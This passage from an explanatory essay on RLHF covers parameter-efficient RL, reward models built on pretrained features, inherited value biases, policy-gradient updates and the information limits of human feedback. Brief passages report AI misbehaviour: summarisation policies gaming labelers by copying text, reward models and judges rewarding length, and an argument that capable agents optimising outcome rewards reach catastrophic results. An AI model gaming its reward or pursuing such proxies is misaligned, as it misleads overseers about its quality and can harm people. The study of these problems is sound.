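Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this account by showing how little of a model has to change. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Schulman found that in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest standard version, with about 3 million trained parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, performed as well as training all the weights.

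Morris and colleagues went much further, training only a few numbers that set how far the weights move along each of a set of fixed random directions. They tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
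| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. During training, the policy wrote about 90,000 answers, so it may have received tens of thousands of bits. But once the random directions are fixed, the finished model differs from the original only by those 208 bits. On a harder group of six benchmarks, training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

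The model may have learned little. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making answers longer. Their results give this some support. In the setup used for the harder benchmarks, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K without training, so part of the jump from 76% probably came from presenting answers in the right form. Meta's Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about ten times as many as Qwen for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

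Evidence from individual tokens also supports this. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each trained model's top token differed from the original's at only 1% to 4% of positions, and it was nearly always among the original's top five. Inserting the trained model's tokens at those positions gave the original model the same accuracy, while random substitutions there did not help. The small number of differing tokens and the failure of random substitutions are more informative than the matching accuracy, which was almost guaranteed because the corrected text is essentially what the trained model would have written.

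Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* that weights move in nearly a straight line during this kind of training. They extrapolated from the first 15–20% of a run and got models that scored within about 1 percentage point of the fully trained ones on a mathematics test. This shows that the later steps added little new direction, but the change itself could still have been large, because the direction has a component for every weight.

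More trainable parameters can even hurt. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that LoRA adapters worked across a range of small sizes but collapsed at large ones. A more constrained design with under 0.6% of the model's parameters stayed competitive with full training.

A large improvement does not prove that the reward supplied much information, because training can also bring out an ability the model already had. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on rewards assigned by coin toss, which carry no information about which answers are correct. Yet in four of eight runs from one partly trained version of the open model OLMo-2, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic across twelve versions from the same stage of training, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.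 An earlier version gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones.

All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to fields such as creative writing, where human preferences matter most. Teaching a model to complete math problems correctly may take far fewer bits than teaching it what people value across every kind of request.

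Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that when a highly capable agent pursues a fixed reward based only on outcomes, avoiding catastrophe takes more information about what people want than a designer can practically supply. Under the paper's conditions, an agent given less information finds extreme outcomes that score well but are catastrophic for people. A reward fitted to people's choices cannot contain more information about what they want than the record of those choices does. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can produce good outcomes from the same imperfect reward. How many bits are enough therefore depends on how hard the policy optimises, as well as on how much it learned in pretraining.

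## What the reward model takes from pretraining

A reward model starts from the same kind of pretrained network as the policy, so it can represent most of what matters in an answer before it trains on any comparisons.

### Replacing the output layer

At each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. A reward model replaces this layer with one that usually maps the hidden state at the answer's last token to the score, as Wang, Lin and colleagues explain in *WorldPM* (2025). The hidden state reflects the whole answer only at the last token.

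score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state and w₁ to w_d are the weights of the new scoring layer. This layer has few weights. For example, a network with 2 billion parameters may have a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so its scoring layer has 2,048 weights.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) points out that the scoring layer's weights are learned entirely from preference data, while the rest of the network starts with general representations learned from its text corpus. Developers usually then adjust the whole network. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, researchers added scoring layers to Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and trained every parameter on preference comparisons.

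### Features that already exist

If the network's hidden state already encodes whether an answer is correct or polite, the comparisons only have to determine how much each quality counts. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) tests whether hidden states encode correctness. The researchers recorded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it solved mathematics problems, averaged them over each solution and reduced the result to 50 numbers. A linear classifier could then tell right solutions from wrong ones about 80% of the time, whichever layer the numbers came from.

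Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, built a reward model this way for answers about images. They took captions from the web and changed a detail in each, such as the colour of a fence. They then froze the pretrained network and trained a scoring layer to prefer the original caption to the altered one. With a 32-billion-parameter network, the reward model matched or beat GPT-4o on three tests of reward models. They used labelled data only to choose which layer's hidden state to score. The best layer was never the last one, which standard reward models use. In the largest network, it was twelve layers below the top.

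The training pairs determined which features the reward model weighted. Li and colleagues split the altered captions in half by kind of change and trained a scoring layer on each half. The two layers had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations (details that are not in the image). When the rejected captions came from a language model instead of small edits, the two captions in each pair also differed in authorship, length and style, and the resulting reward model scored below chance on a standard test.

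### How many comparisons the weights need

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the simplest case. They assumed that the pretrained features stay fixed, that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With d features and n comparisons, the fitted weights satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

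error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The error is the root-mean-square mistake in the predicted score gap between two answers, taken over the pairs that people compared. The constant C depends on the range of the rewards. When the log term is small, the error shrinks roughly as √(d/n). For d = 2,048 features, √(d/n) is 0.32 with n = 20,480 comparisons and 0.16 with n = 81,920, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

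Pretraining helps so much because the number of possible answers does not appear in the formula. Without shared features, a reward model would need a separate score for every answer, so d would in effect be the number of possible answers. No comparison would then help score an answer nobody had judged. With pretrained features, d falls to a few thousand, and each comparison affects the scores of all answers that share the same features.

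Even fewer comparisons may be enough if people care about only a few features. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show that if only k of the d features matter, the squared error with n comparisons can fall as k log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. With 20 relevant features out of 2,048, reaching the same error takes about 22 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants. The method does not require identifying the relevant features in advance. In their experiments on language-model preference data, methods that exploit this sparsity predicted choices more accurately than standard ones.

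### When the comparisons miss something

The error formula applies only to differences that the comparisons cover. If no pair in the dataset contrasts an answer that contains an invented quotation with one that doesn't, the data doesn't determine the weight on that feature. The reward model could then predict every recorded choice well and still give high scores to answers full of invented quotations.

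A policy trained to maximize scores can choose such answers. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible answers in which picking the highest-scoring one falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. A pessimistic method avoids this problem by lowering each answer's score according to how poorly the comparisons cover its features. They proved that the policy's shortfall then shrinks as √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the features of the best answers well enough. Their analysis also gives a theoretical reason for the KL penalty.

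Real reward models depart from the linear case in other ways:

- **The features change.** Ouyang and colleagues trained the whole network, as most developers do. With 7 billion trainable parameters and 1.4 million comparisons, d/n would be 5,000, and the formula would guarantee nothing useful. In practice such training works, presumably because it starts from good features and needs to change them only a little.
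- **The fixed features may be inadequate.** In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a scoring layer on a frozen network matched full training on altered captions. But on 15,000 curated pairs from a dataset built with AI feedback, training the whole network raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%.
- **The curve may not hold for small datasets.** Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.
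- **People's choices don't fit one scale exactly**, as the inconsistent loops in Chatbot Arena's votes suggest.

There is also some evidence that a linear reward model can be enough. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that one predicted 66% of choices in Anthropic's comparison data, against 62% for a fully trained GPT-2. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and a modern network might well have beaten the linear model.

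### Pretraining on votes and edits

If better features reduce the need for human comparisons, an extra stage of training on preference data that costs little to collect might improve those features further. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They collected 5.8 million pairs of StackExchange answers with different vote scores, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism. They trained language models on these pairs, then on small datasets for tasks such as judging summaries or ethical questions.

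The extra stage clearly helped models with more than about 1 billion parameters when the final dataset had only 500 pairs. It helped less with 5,000 pairs, and smaller models did not appear to benefit. Labelling each text as good or bad worked better than training on the forum rankings, probably because the final task often required a different ranking. Training on preferences alone usually did worse than skipping the stage, and the stage helped only when the model also kept learning to predict the text of the better answer. Askell and colleagues suspected that preference training alone encouraged shortcuts, such as judging by length.

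Wang and colleagues scaled up the approach with about 15 million StackExchange pairs and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They chose StackExchange because its pairs gave better results on every benchmark than Reddit's or Quora's when they trained on 800,000 pairs from each forum. Pairs from its mathematics board alone predicted general human preferences equally well.

More forum data made models of every size better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved consistently, while the smallest did not improve. On tests of subjective preference, including Chatbot Arena votes, no model improved steadily with more data. Wang and colleagues suggest that style is part of the reason. With more training, the models relied less on an answer's length, but some of the people and AI judges who labelled the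 tests favoured longer answers.

The forum stage was still useful preparation for training on ordinary preference data. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's style-adjusted accuracy without and with that stage.

| Test | 7,000 pairs (HelpSteer2) | 100,000 pairs (UltraFeedback) | 800,000 pairs (RLHFlow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
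| Correct mathematics answers | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Correct code | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Polished but wrong answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

On these four tests, 7,000 pairs after the forum stage gave better results than 100,000 pairs without it. That was not true of every test in the study, and the datasets differ in quality as well as size. The gains were also much smaller for Chatbot Arena votes than for mathematics and code. Forum data therefore seems better at replacing comparisons about correctness than comparisons about taste, which programs can't settle either.

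*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes POLAR, a method that does not need votes. POLAR takes two answers from one language model and a third from another, and learns to score the two from the same model as more alike. People then rank answers for a final round of training. The drawback is that developers must supply a reference answer for every prompt, because the finished reward model scores an answer by its similarity to the reference.

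Dou and colleagues used these reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy that initially averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks. Training with a 7-billion-parameter POLAR model raised the average to 63.2, while training with a version that had skipped the POLAR pretraining raised it to 60.8. The pretraining accounted for 2.4 points of the 6.7-point gain. The version without it had predicted human preferences nearly as well, so tests of preference prediction can miss differences that matter in reinforcement learning.

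Newer work draws on other cheap sources. *WildReward* (2026) uses feedback from people's ordinary conversations with chatbots. A 2026 method by Li and colleagues trains a text reward model to prefer the real continuation of a web page to one taken from a different page. But quantity alone is not enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on almost every popular open preference dataset, separately and combined, did no better than one trained on the paper's own curated mixture.

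### Values the comparisons did not supply

A reward model can also inherit unintended biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined this in models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

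The method behind that result, exhaustive token search, treats every token in a model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question. The reward model scores each one, so researchers can rank them all without relying on a sample. Christian and colleagues combined this method with dictionaries that psychologists use to classify words by the values they express. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

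Ten leading reward models scored answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The difference was moderate (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Even so, the top ten answers from Llama-based models included more communion words than agency words on average, 3.7 against 2.3. The top ten from Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words.

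The comparison of these ten models was not controlled, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters while all six Llama-based models had 8 billion or fewer. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern before any reward training. They found it in the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both the original pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

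As in DPO, they also treated the log ratio of two models' probabilities for an answer as a reward that would turn the first model into the second. Rare tokens can have huge ratios even though neither model would ever write them, so the researchers multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. Among 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for turning the small Gemma model into the small Llama model. "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

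### Whether more comparisons remove the difference

To see how far preference data could override this starting point, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models, using the same comparisons and settings for both models in each pair. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from another.

With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs, the amount of data mattered more than its source, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons, and remained in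 the run with 106,000.

A pair of reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text and may have preserved its leanings too, so the result does not show that 630,000 ordinary comparisons would fail to remove the difference. Christian and colleagues' own runs used LoRA, and training the whole network might have removed more of the difference.

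The experiments show that two reward models can learn from identical comparisons and still disagree about values, so the disagreement cannot come from the labelers' biases. They do not establish 100,000 as a general threshold, because that figure comes from models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, two dimensions of value and one-word answers. Other values might need more or less data. The earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but a preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on how a model scores a page of medical advice. Christian and colleagues measured reward scores, not the behaviour of policies trained on them.

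The linear case suggests why the difference lasts. Preference datasets contain many requests for code, explanations and advice, but probably few pairs that contrast freedom with love. Training has little effect on features the comparisons don't cover, so the pretrained network still determines how those features affect the score. A larger dataset is likely to cover more of them, which fits the smaller difference at about 100,000 comparisons, but the study did not test this explanation.

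The KL penalty cannot correct this kind of leaning, because it only pulls the policy back towards its own pretrained starting point. If a developer builds both the policy and the reward model on Llama, the same leaning can enter through both the reference policy and the reward.

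## How a reward model's scores train the policy on its own samples

The reinforcement learning stage needs prompts but no new labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers supplied the 31,000 prompts.

### One training step

1. The training program picks a prompt.
2. The policy writes several answers, sampled from its current distribution.
3. The reward model scores each answer.
4. The program subtracts the KL penalty from each score.
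5. It subtracts a baseline, which is roughly the result to expect for that prompt. What remains is the answer's advantage.
6. It changes the policy's weights so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely.
7. The updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Step 6 follows the policy gradient. For K answers y₁ to y_K to a prompt x, it is

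update = average over the K answers of A(yᵢ) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

A(y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − b

Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer y under the policy, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference policy. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that raises the log probability of y fastest. Supervised fine-tuning follows this direction for an answer a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answer, and the advantage A(y) determines the size of the update and whether it follows or opposes that direction.

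The policy trains on its own answers because they give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of its average reward. The average reward for a prompt is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all possible answers, and its gradient is the sum of r(x, y) × ∇π(y | x). Since ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π, this equals the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x), which is the average of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) over answers drawn from the policy. There are too many possible answers to compute this average exactly, but it can be estimated by sampling from the current policy. Answers from an older policy or another model would give the wrong average unless the program corrected for the difference.

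The **KL penalty** in the second formula depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so an answer 100 times more likely than under the reference policy lost 0.02 × log 100, or 0.09 points. An answer that has become less likely gets a small bonus.

The **baseline b** makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose every score were 100 points higher, which would change nothing about which answers are better. Without a baseline, training would push up every answer the policy happened to sample, including the bad ones. Subtracting b removes this effect without changing the average update, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own answers is zero. (It is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1.)

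### A worked example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, which the reference policy writes equally often. The reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, and β is 1. Multiplying each answer's probability by exp(score/β) and rescaling gives the ideal policy, which writes the four answers 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of the time.

The policy starts identical to the reference policy, so the penalty is zero and the average score is 0.5. With 0.5 as the baseline, the advantages are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The table shows the result of applying the exact average update, with a step size of 1 and one adjustable weight per answer.

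| | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 1 update | 35% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| After 2 updates | 44% | 26% | 17% | 12% | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| After 5 updates | 59% | 22% | 12% | 7% | 1.33 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Ideal policy | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 1.49 | 0.44 | 1.05 |

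The answer scoring 1 first gains probability and then loses some. Its score was above the original policy's average, but the average rises as the policy improves, and training favours only answers that score above the current average.

Training stops changing the policy once every answer has the same score after the penalty, because no score is then above or below the baseline and all the advantages are zero. At that point the best answer is 2.58 times as likely as it was at the start, so the penalty subtracts log 2.58, or 0.95 points, from its score and leaves 1.05. The worst answer is about one-eighth as likely as it was at the start, so the penalty adds 2.05 points to its score, which also brings it to 1.05.

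Mean reward has nearly tripled without any new human labels. The example takes the scores as given, so it doesn't show whether people would like the answers better.

Real updates are noisier because the policy samples only a few answers at a time. Four draws from the starting policy miss the best answer 32% of the time. If those draws scored 1, 0, 0 and −1, the baseline would be 0, and the update would make the answer scoring 1 more likely and the one scoring −1 less likely, but the best answer would gain nothing. Such accidents average out only over many batches, which is one reason reinforcement learning uses so many samples.

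### How real systems run the step

InstructGPT's policy wrote one answer to each of 512 prompts per batch. The whole run covered 256,000 answers, or 500 batches, and each prompt came up about eight times. The baseline came from a second network, the value function, because a batch had no other answers to the same prompt whose scores could be averaged. The value function predicted the reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. Ouyang and colleagues started this network from the reward model's weights. Stiennon and colleagues did the same, and kept the value function entirely separate from the policy so that its early updates could not damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

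PPO, which both projects used, also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With InstructGPT's setting, PPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved 20% in the direction its advantage favours. This kind of limit let Stiennon and colleagues train on each batch four times before the policy generated new answers.

Newer systems often drop the value function. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), in which the baseline for each answer is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the best one has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 2.

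Developers can fix the weight of the KL penalty, β, in advance or adjust it during training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used both methods in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. For the second, they chose a target KL divergence, and the program raised or lowered β by up to 2% per batch to stay near it. Their labelers judged short story continuations only on how positive or how descriptive they were, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

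A stronger KL penalty does not preserve everything the model learned in pretraining. InstructGPT's policies became worse at some standard language tests, and in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 100 times its usual value didn't fully reverse the decline. Adding ordinary pretraining text to the training reversed more of it. The final models trained on about 2 million pretraining examples, eight for every answer scored in reinforcement learning.

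Training can also stop well short of the ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text was. They estimated the ideal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and weighting each by exp(reward/β). After 2 million training samples, the trained policy's reward was still clearly below the best possible at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

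*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, leaves unlabelled instruction-following and agentic prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether answers met complex constraints. The recipe also adds a length penalty to the reward model's score, an example of how rules can provide another source of reward without labels.

### How many scored samples each label supports

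The table compares the number of human judgements in five early runs with the number of samples the reward model scored during reinforcement learning. The last column divides the number of scored samples by the number of clips or answers people judged, rather than by the number of judgements, because ranking nine answers takes much more reading than choosing between two.

| Run | Human judgements | Scored in training | Scored per judgement | Scored per item judged |
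|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Atari game (2017) | 5,500 comparisons of clips | 50 million timesteps | 9,100 | 182 |
| Story continuations (2019) | 5,000 choices from four answers | 2 million answers | 400 | 100 |
| Summaries (2019) | 60,000 choices from four answers | 2 million answers | 33 | 8 |
| Summaries (2020) | 64,832 comparisons | 1 million answers | 15 | 8 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,207 rankings of four to nine answers | 256,000 answers | 8 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

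The Atari figures come from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Each clip lasted 25 timesteps, so people saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million timesteps, or 0.55%. The last column counts timesteps for the Atari run and answers for the others.

The savings were large enough that labels no longer dominated the cost. The same paper estimates that the computing for one game cost about $25 and that five hours of labelling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. It concludes that reducing labelling further would bring diminishing returns.

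The later language experiments have much lower ratios. InstructGPT's policy trained on roughly as many answers as people had ranked, and on only 0.2 to 1.3 answers per ranked pair, so a huge number of extra samples cannot explain its results. One difference is that the reward model scored answers from the policy as it changed, whereas most of the answers people ranked came from earlier, supervised models.

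A reward model can also be reused across runs, which the count for a single run leaves out. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes, each with and without the added pretraining text, against one 6-billion-parameter reward model. Across those six runs, it scored about 1.5 million answers after being trained on a single set of human rankings. Using a smaller reward model with the largest policy also saved computation, and a 175-billion-parameter reward model had been unstable to train.

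In many current systems, the ratio of answers the reward model scores to answers people judged depends mainly on how many answers the policy writes per prompt and how many times training goes through the prompts. The HelpSteer3 work took its reinforcement learning prompts from the reward model's own training set. The reward model behind its best results used up to 32,413 comparisons in general topics, science and code, each with two answers and labels from at least three people. The reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO, needs at least two answers per prompt, so one full pass scores at least as many answers as people judged. With 16 answers per prompt, one pass would score eight times as many answers as people judged.

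Rufus-Air's prompts come from Anthropic's human preference data, but its reinforcement learning doesn't use the preferences recorded there. Instead, a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores all the answers. Any number of developers can reuse an open reward model this way, so there is no fixed limit on how many samples can be scored using the labels it was trained on.

### What the early studies gained

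People clearly preferred the policies trained with human feedback in all three early language studies, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison.

| Trained with human feedback | Compared with | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 774 million parameters (2019) | Supervised model of the same size | 97% |
| News summaries, 774 million parameters (2019) | Supervised model of the same size | 80% |
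| Reddit summaries, 1.3 billion parameters (2020) | Summaries by the posts' authors | 61% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters (2022) | Supervised model of the same size | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters (2022) | GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 85% |

The highest win rates are the least trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation policies had mostly learned to copy. On news articles, the policy copied 98% of its summary sentences whole, and labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the policy's summary 60% of the time. Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, against 19 of 30 from the supervised model. But they had wanted good summaries in new words, and they suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

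Their story continuations worked better. People preferred the policy trained on 5,000 choices to the original model 88% of the time for positive writing and 86% for descriptive writing. Quadrupling the number of choices brought no clear improvement. For positive writing, people also preferred the policy trained on human choices to one trained on scores from an existing classifier of product reviews 77% of the time, so the human labels contained information that the classifier's scores lacked.

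Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers more closely and got more convincing summaries. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time, while a supervised model about ten times larger won 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from the policies writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate of their 6.7-billion-parameter policy by about 5 points, but it remained near 65%. Labelers gave 45% of this larger policy's summaries the top overall mark, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size. The larger policy also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had trained only on Reddit posts.

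InstructGPT extended the gains to general requests. Labelers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and those who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Giving GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples reduced the largest InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%, so prompting alone could achieve some of the improvement. Labelers also preferred the largest InstructGPT 78% of the time to a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of public language tasks. Those tasks were mostly classification and short questions, while customers mainly wanted open-ended writing.

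None of these win rates isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the policies also benefited from tens of thousands of human judgements that the supervised models had not used. A fairer test would have labellers spend the same amount of time writing more demonstrations for the supervised models. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to run this test but could not afford it after thousands of hours of labelling.

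More recent evaluations often replace human judges with a model. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with one reward model raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard, an automatic test of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. A policy trained with their multilingual reward model scored only 69.8, even though that reward model had done better on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and was much less influenced by answer length. The larger gain may therefore be partly because the first reward model and the automatic judge both favor long answers.

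### Three things that "amplify" can mean

People often say that reinforcement learning amplifies human feedback. "Amplifies" can refer to the number of scored samples, how much the policy changes, or the amount of information about what people want.

A reward model lets developers score more answers for each human comparison. Once they have the model, computing costs are the main limit on how many answers it scores, and the number of human comparisons stays the same.

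The change in behaviour per label can also be large. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices to move their policies 6 nats from the original model on descriptive writing and 10 nats on positive writing. By the usual formula, picking the best of N continuations would take about 1,100 continuations per story to move 6 nats and about 60,000 to move 10, which is more than people could have read.

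Developers can increase this change using the same labels. In the four-answer example, halving β to 0.5 while keeping the scores the same raises the best answer's share from 64% to 86% and the KL divergence from 0.44 to 0.93 nats. A bigger change is therefore not evidence that the policy has learned more about people.

Reinforcement learning can take the policy further from what people want. In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested a model that could give only two answers to a single prompt. Two-thirds of people preferred the first answer, and the model initially gave it 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushed that share close to 100%. Strengthening the KL penalty kept it near 77%, but no value of β could bring it down to two-thirds, because a higher score can only raise an answer's share above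 its starting point. That does little harm if one answer is correct, but it matters if the aim is to reflect a range of tastes.

Scoring more answers gives the policy more information about the reward model, but no new information about what people want. If labelers would have preferred the second of the four answers to the first, training would still move the policy towards writing the first one 64% of the time, however many samples it used. Yet people did prefer the trained policies' answers in the early studies, so something other than new human information must explain the improvement.

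## Why training on scored samples helps although it adds no human information

RLHF does better than supervised models partly because it uses extra human comparisons. DPO learns from the same comparisons without a reward model or fresh samples, but *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industry and open-source results in which training on scored samples does better than DPO. Researchers disagree about why scoring new answers helps when it adds no information about what people want.

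### The limit on what scores can contain

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about its source. Let W stand for what people want, L for their labels and S for the scored samples. If S depends on W only through L, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; L)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Sampling at random does not get around the limit. As *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains, randomness inside a training process can change its course, but it adds information about the source only if it is correlated with the source. The random numbers that a program uses to sample an answer have no connection with the labelers.

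RLHF doesn't meet the condition, however, because the labels are not the only input. The reward model and the policy both start from a pretrained network, and people wrote most of the text it learned from. With P for the pretrained network, the limit becomes

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; L, P) = I(W; P) + I(W; L | P)

The first term on the right is the information the network already contains about what people want, and the second is what the labels add. Suppose the comparisons show that people dislike factual errors, but none of them concerns chemistry. A network that can detect mistakes in chemistry can still give a faulty chemistry answer a low score. That score contains correct information about what people want that the labels alone could not have supplied.

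A reward model can correctly score answers nobody judged because it starts from a pretrained network. This doesn't explain why RLHF would beat DPO, since a DPO policy also starts from a pretrained network.

The inequality also ignores how much computation learning takes. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. Its only inputs were the rules and a learning algorithm, both short, so by the usual measures of information it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues argue that those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and show that computation can increase it.

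They did not study RLHF. The rules of a game determine who has won, but no calculation can reveal a preference that is missing from both the labels and the pretrained network. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that more computation can improve access to the information in fixed data but cannot produce more information than the complete inputs contain. Scored samples may therefore help by putting existing information into a form that the policy can learn from.

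### Why RLHF and DPO should give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues begin with a proof that, under ideal conditions, the detour through a reward model achieves nothing. It uses DPO's formula, which turns any policy π into a reward model:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

Suppose that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions, and that training always finds the best fit. RLHF first fits the reward function that makes the labelers' choices most probable. DPO fits the same function by the same criterion, but expresses it directly as a policy. Reinforcement learning can then only convert RLHF's reward function into the policy that DPO already produces. This result holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers, provided the network can represent the best policy.

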